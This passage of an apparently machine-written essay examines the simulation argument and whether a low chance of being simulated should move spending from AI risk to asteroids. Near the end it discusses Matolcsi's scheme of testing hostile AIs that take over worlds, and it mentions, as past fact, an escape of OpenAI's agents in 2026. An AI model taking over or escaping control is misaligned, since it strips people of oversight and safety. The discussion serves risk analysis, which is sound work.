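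- R_Cal is the number of human minds that one person in an advanced civilisation could simulate in real time with all the computing power available to that person.
- f_Civ is the share of people in a civilisation's whole history who have such power.
- f_Ded is the share of this power that they devote to simulating conscious minds.

There are then f_Civ · f_Ded · R_Cal simulated people for each unsimulated person, and this product replaces f_P · f_I · N in Bostrom's formula.

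R_Cal could be enormous. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard put the human brain at 10^16 operations per second and the physical limit for a kilogram of matter at about 10^50. A computer with the mass of a brain, working at a billionth of that limit, could run 1.4 × 10^25 minds. If one person in a thousand had such a computer, using about one part in 10^22 of its capacity for simulations would be enough to bring f_sim to one half. A ban would have to be almost perfect to keep f_sim low, and Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard themselves note that infrequent violations could make it substantial.

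They reach a much lower figure by adding the cost of everything around the simulated minds. C_Env is the cost of simulating a person's surroundings divided by the cost of simulating the mind. f_Eff measures efficiency: if each simulated operation takes twenty physical ones, f_Eff is 0.05. The number of people at one level of simulation, divided by the number at the level that runs it, is

f_Pop = (f_Civ · f_Ded · R_Cal · f_Eff) / (1 + C_Env)

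If simulated people also become advanced and use all the computing power they can get, the simulators' hardware has to do that work as well, because the simulated computers are part of those people's surroundings. C_Env is then at least f_Civ · R_Cal, so f_Civ and R_Cal cancel, which leaves f_Pop below f_Ded · f_Eff. Summing over all levels of nested simulations shows that f_sim cannot exceed f_Pop. If people devote a fifth of their computing power to simulations and f_Eff is 0.05, f_sim is at most 1%. Even if simulated people used their computers only for further simulations, f_sim could not exceed f_Eff, which Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think is most likely under 50%.

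The AI catastrophe in Ćirković's argument would lower f_Civ, which has cancelled out of the upper limit, so it would not change the limit. A singleton's ban would still reduce the limit by lowering f_Ded, but on these assumptions we would probably be unsimulated even if no civilisation ever imposed one.

The result depends on simulators letting simulated civilisations develop long enough to build powerful computers. If they stop each run before then, C_Env can stay small, and the huge value of R_Cal dominates again. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard acknowledge that they could not reach their conclusion without simulations inside simulations. But Greene, Turchin and colleagues and *Our Reality* all give reasons why simulators might stop runs at about the point where powerful computers appear. Stopping early saves computing power and allows far more simulations of people at our stage.

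### What would stop every simulator?

The dispute over step 3 is about how many independent actors could run simulations, and what would stop all of them. A singleton cannot control distant civilisations or an AI that has destroyed its makers. Fear of termination could restrain actors who never communicate, since each can work through Greene's reasoning alone, but it would not restrain those who accept the risk or feel sure that they are not simulated. The computing power required limits the total number of simulations only if simulators allow simulations within simulations.

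If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible for our civilisation, Saad puts the chance that nobody will run them on a large scale at about 25%. That includes about 5% for humans enforcing a universal ban and about 15% for our losing control to artificial agents that choose not to run them. These are one philosopher's guesses, and by "large" he means tens of thousands of minds rather than a whole human history. Even so, 25% is far below the near-universal abstention that Ćirković's argument needs, both from surviving civilisations and from the AIs that replace the others.

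## Whether a low chance of being simulated should change which risks come first

If Ćirković's argument succeeds and we can be confident that nobody is simulating us, he thinks the most important consequence is that we should put more resources into preventing disasters such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, advice that Baum and Tonn quote. He also draws the wider lesson that speculation about what is real could, in principle, influence practical policy on risk.

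The advice assumes that preventing these disasters is worth less inside a simulation than outside one, though this premise does not appear in the abstract or the editors' summary. There are two possible reasons for it, both of them reconstructions. First, the operators control events, so they could delete an approaching asteroid or restore a saved copy of the world after a nuclear war. Second, they might end the simulation soon anyway, so averting a disaster would gain the inhabitants little time. Stafforini (2013) had already offered something like the first reason in *The simulation argument and human extinction*, a post on the Felicifia forum, which argued that if simulated people killed themselves off, the simulators would plausibly restart the simulation very quickly. Another contributor replied that the replacements might not achieve what we would have achieved.

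Suppose that a project such as a programme to track asteroids is worth V if we are not simulated and nothing if we are. If p is the probability that we are simulated, the project's expected value is (1 − p)V. When p falls from 90% to 10%, this value rises from 0.1V to 0.9V, so a programme that looked wasteful may now be worth its cost.

Few people start at 90%, however. For someone who starts at about 20%, the figure that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom, even completely refuting the simulation hypothesis would raise the value only from 0.8V to V. Lowering the probability from 33% to 25%, as in the earlier example of what Ćirković's argument might achieve, raises the value by an eighth. Estimates of what an asteroid programme would accomplish are surely uncertain by more than that.

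The effect is largest for people who were almost certain that they were simulated. If p falls from 99.9% to 99%, the value of the effort rises tenfold, although we would still very probably be in a simulation. The advice therefore depends on a large proportional increase in the chance that we are not simulated, which can happen even if p stays high.

### What disasters cost inside a simulation

Preventing a catastrophe can still be worthwhile in a simulation. If simulated people are conscious, a nuclear war would hurt and kill them just as it would anyone else, and preventing it would spare them that unless the operators intervened or ended the simulation first. A simulation mainly threatens the long future. Saad points out that even a tiny, constant yearly probability of shutdown reduces the expected value of distant events much more than that of near ones. With a probability of 0.1% a year,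 for example, a simulation has a 90% chance of lasting another century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a chance of about one in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. People who want to prevent nuclear war for their children's sake can therefore almost ignore the risk of shutdown, unlike those who want to protect generations a million years away.

Much of the case for reducing traditional risks doesn't depend on the distant future. In the last paper of the special issue, Baum argues that people who reject arguments based on the far future may still have reason to act, because the actions bring benefits soon or serve other purposes. He thinks this holds for actions against "probably a large majority" of the total threat. These benefits would change little if we learned that we were probably not simulated.

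It is also doubtful that operators would protect us. Saad suggests that a civilisation might simulate many variations of the 21st century to estimate how likely nuclear war is, and operators with that aim would have to let the wars happen. In a reply to Stafforini, Aron Vallinder imagines posthumans who run ancestor simulations at great speed to learn what surviving civilisations have in common and copy it. Our research on existential risk might then help people outside the simulation as well. Vallinder adds that the simulators might shut the simulations down once they had their answer, and warns against arguments that assume too much about what posthumans want.

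### Asteroids, nuclear war and AI

The factor (1 − p), where p is the probability that we are in a simulation, also applies to work on AI risk. Suppose an asteroid programme is worth 6 units outside a simulation, an AI safety programme is worth 10, and both are worth nothing inside one. Their expected values are 0.6 and 1 if p is 90%, and 5.4 and 9 if p is 10%, so AI comes first in both cases. A lower p is a reason to spend more on both programmes and less on things that are worth as much inside a simulation as outside one, but it is not a reason to move money from AI to asteroids.

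The probability that we are simulated, p, can change which programme ranks first only if the two programmes keep different shares of their value inside a simulation. For example, suppose the asteroid programme is worth 10 outside a simulation and nothing inside one, while the AI programme is worth 8 outside and 4 inside. If p is 90%, the AI programme has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 1. If p is 10%, the asteroid programme does, 9 to 7.6. The two are equal when p is one third.

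The operators of a simulation might be more willing to prevent an asteroid impact than a dangerous AI. If they want to see how people behave, they can remove an asteroid without spoiling the experiment. A dangerous AI results from the inhabitants' own decisions, which the operators may want to leave alone. But nuclear war and misused biotechnology also result from human decisions, so this reasoning would support the paper's advice only for asteroids and supervolcanoes.

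Timing probably matters more. Asteroid impacts large enough to threaten the species are so rare that a programme against them has to run for a very long time before it is likely to prevent one. If our simulation has twenty years left, the programme will almost certainly achieve nothing, while preventing an AI catastrophe ten years from now would give everybody another ten years of life. A lower p therefore favours work on natural hazards over work on AI, because it makes a long future more likely.

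AI work could instead lose more of its value inside a simulation than work on earlier dangers, in which case a lower p would favour AI work. This would happen if operators usually stop a run when superintelligence appears, as several of the writers discussed earlier expect, because making that superintelligence safe would then not help the inhabitants. Neither the abstract nor the editors' summary describes the simulators' motives in a way that would settle which effect is larger.

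Perhaps Ćirković meant to compare traditional risks with termination risk. If so, the advice is sound, because nobody can shut down a world that is not a simulation. If termination is removed from Bostrom's 2002 ranking, superintelligence moves up one place.

Giving simulation shutdown a lower priority would free few resources. In 2023 Saad still described research on what might trigger a shutdown and how to avoid one as underexplored, so there can't be much money to transfer. Bostrom notes that our own actions might prompt a shutdown, or that its causes might have nothing to do with us. A policy could help only in the first case, and it would mostly consist of avoiding actions that might provoke the simulators, such as running ancestor simulations ourselves.

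### Why we are not simulated

So far V has stayed fixed while p changed. But V depends on why we are not simulated, and this is a serious difficulty for the advice.

Stafforini considers Bostrom's three possibilities. If humanity is going to die out soon, efforts to save it achieve little. If we are simulated, the simulators will probably start again after we go extinct. Extinction is roughly as bad as classical utilitarians believe only if posthumans never run ancestor simulations, because it would then destroy a long future we could have had. Stafforini concludes that anyone who thinks posthumans might run such simulations should consider extinction much less serious than they did before.

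Ćirković's argument makes two of these possibilities more credible: that civilisations fail and that the survivors abstain. The table shows how each change affects the value of preventing extinction. It assumes that this value is close to V when posthumans abstain, as Stafforini suggests, and, for simplicity, that it is zero otherwise.

| | Civilisations fail | Survivors abstain | We are simulated | Value of effort |
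|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | V/3 |
| Evidence that survivors abstain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | V/2 |
| Evidence that civilisations fail | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | V/4 |

The probability that we are simulated falls to 25% in both cases, but the value of trying to prevent catastrophe rises in one and drops below its starting point in the other. To decide whether to spend more on prevention, we would need to know which half of Ćirković's argument accounts for most of the fall in probability.

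Carlsmith (2022) makes a similar point in *A Stranger Priority*. If we are not simulated, there are probably few simulated people like us, and one obvious explanation is that civilisations like ours never become advanced enough to create them. Learning that we are not simulated might therefore be bad news about our future.

Stafforini may be too bleak about the first possibility, that civilisations generally destroy themselves. Saad draws nearly the opposite lesson, that we should take near-term catastrophic risks more seriously if the simulation argument fails for this reason. They disagree about whether effort helps. A greater danger deserves more attention if we can reduce it, but if practically every civilisation succumbs, many presumably tried to prevent their destruction and failed.

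Ćirković's argument makes an exception for a singleton, such as a world government. But if AI is the main danger and world government is the remedy, the argument is an odd basis for giving priority to supervolcanoes.

Vallinder thinks this shouldn't change priorities much. Someone who gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third still keeps a third of the original value of preventing extinction, and if that value was astronomical, a third of it is too. The same reply limits how much Ćirković's argument can matter, because if dividing the value of preventing extinction by three hardly changes priorities, raising it by an eighth hardly changes them either.

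### Does being simulated matter for what we do?

Longtermists consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority, and they care about extinction risk chiefly because so many people could live later. Carlsmith notes that a large future is much less likely if we are simulated, because simulating it would take enormous computing resources. He leaves open whether this defeats longtermism or only lowers the value of its projects.

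One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the possibility that we are simulated. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) quotes Michael Vassar's comparison with a man who thinks he is Napoleon. Nearly everyone who thinks they are Napoleon is in a mental institution, but the man should still act like Napoleon, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right. Similarly, we should act as if we are not simulated, because in that case we could affect a vast future. If this is correct, p has no practical importance and there is no reason to follow Ćirković's advice.

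Tomasik doesn't think we can dismiss simulations so easily. If there are many simulated copies of us, a good deed with immediate effects happens many times over, because all the copies make the same choice. He compares the value of actions aimed at the far future (L) with that of actions that help people and animals now (S). For simplicity, far-future actions count only if we are not simulated, while short-term help counts either way. The result is

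L/S = T · D / (E/N + F)

- N is the average amount of experience, in human life-years, that a civilisation produces after it starts to colonise space.
- E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- F is the share of N that consists of detailed simulations of planets at about our stage.
- T is how much more a unit of future experience matters, for example because it is more intense.
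- D is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future reliably.

A larger future does not increase L/S without limit, because for a given F, a civilisation that produces more experience also produces more simulated people like us, which lowers the chance that we are outside a simulation. E/N is tiny, perhaps below 10^−30, so L/S is roughly T · D / F. Tomasik guesses 10,000 for T, one thousandth for D and one millionth for F. These figures make far-future work ten million times more valuable, even though they put the chance that we are not simulated at about one in 10^24 if E/N is 10^−30.

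This calculation partly supports Ćirković. If singletons reduced F a thousandfold, L/S would rise a thousandfold, although we would still almost certainly be simulated. Protecting the long-term future would become more valuable relative to helping people now. But this would apply to any work that protects the future, including work on AI. The inputs are also guesses, and Tomasik stresses that different inputs could reverse the result.

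Simulators might reward us, which further complicates the Napoleon argument. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tentatively concludes that believing we are probably simulated "shouldn't really affect our actions". He doubts the usual reason for this, because the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that a small gift from them would be worth more than everything within our reach. Since he can't tell what they would reward, he relies on ordinary morality, but admits that it is "a little suspicious" for such a large discovery to change nothing.

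These doubts don't undermine Ćirković's wider lesson, which is only that speculation about reality *could* influence policy. Saad gives a stranger example, which he calls "salvation simulations", where people are safe from catastrophe but have misleading evidence that they are in danger. If we set up a fund to run many such simulations in future, that would be evidence that we already live in one. Under evidential decision theory, this counts in favour of the fund, even though the fund could not cause us to be safer.

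### AI risk since 2015

In 2002, Bostrom called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the 21st century. Advanced AI is much closer now than it was then. Saad wrote in 2023 that recent developments had shortened his AI timelines, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a further warning.

AI safety work keeps more of its value in a short-lived simulation if the danger from AI is nearer. A lower chance of being simulated, p, should then do more to raise the priority of asteroid programmes relative to AI work. But a nearer danger also makes AI work more urgent at every value of p. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe expected within a decade has to be done before then, whereas programmes against rare natural hazards can usually be delayed that long with little loss.

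A low chance of being simulated might even make AI more dangerous. In Matolcsi's proposal, a future civilisation that has built safe AI simulates societies that are about to build their own. If a hostile AI takes over a simulated world but leaves its humans alone, the civilisation rewards it with ten real planets. An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in such a test. If it values every planet equally and sparing us means giving up one, it does better to spare us only when it thinks the chance of being tested is above one in eleven.

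Matolcsi concedes that the takeover might still kill many people and that leaving the Earth alone might require an AI to give up more than one planet, though the operators could offer more in return. But if singletons forbid simulations of humanity, there are no such tests, and a hostile AI that knew this would have one less reason to leave anyone alive.
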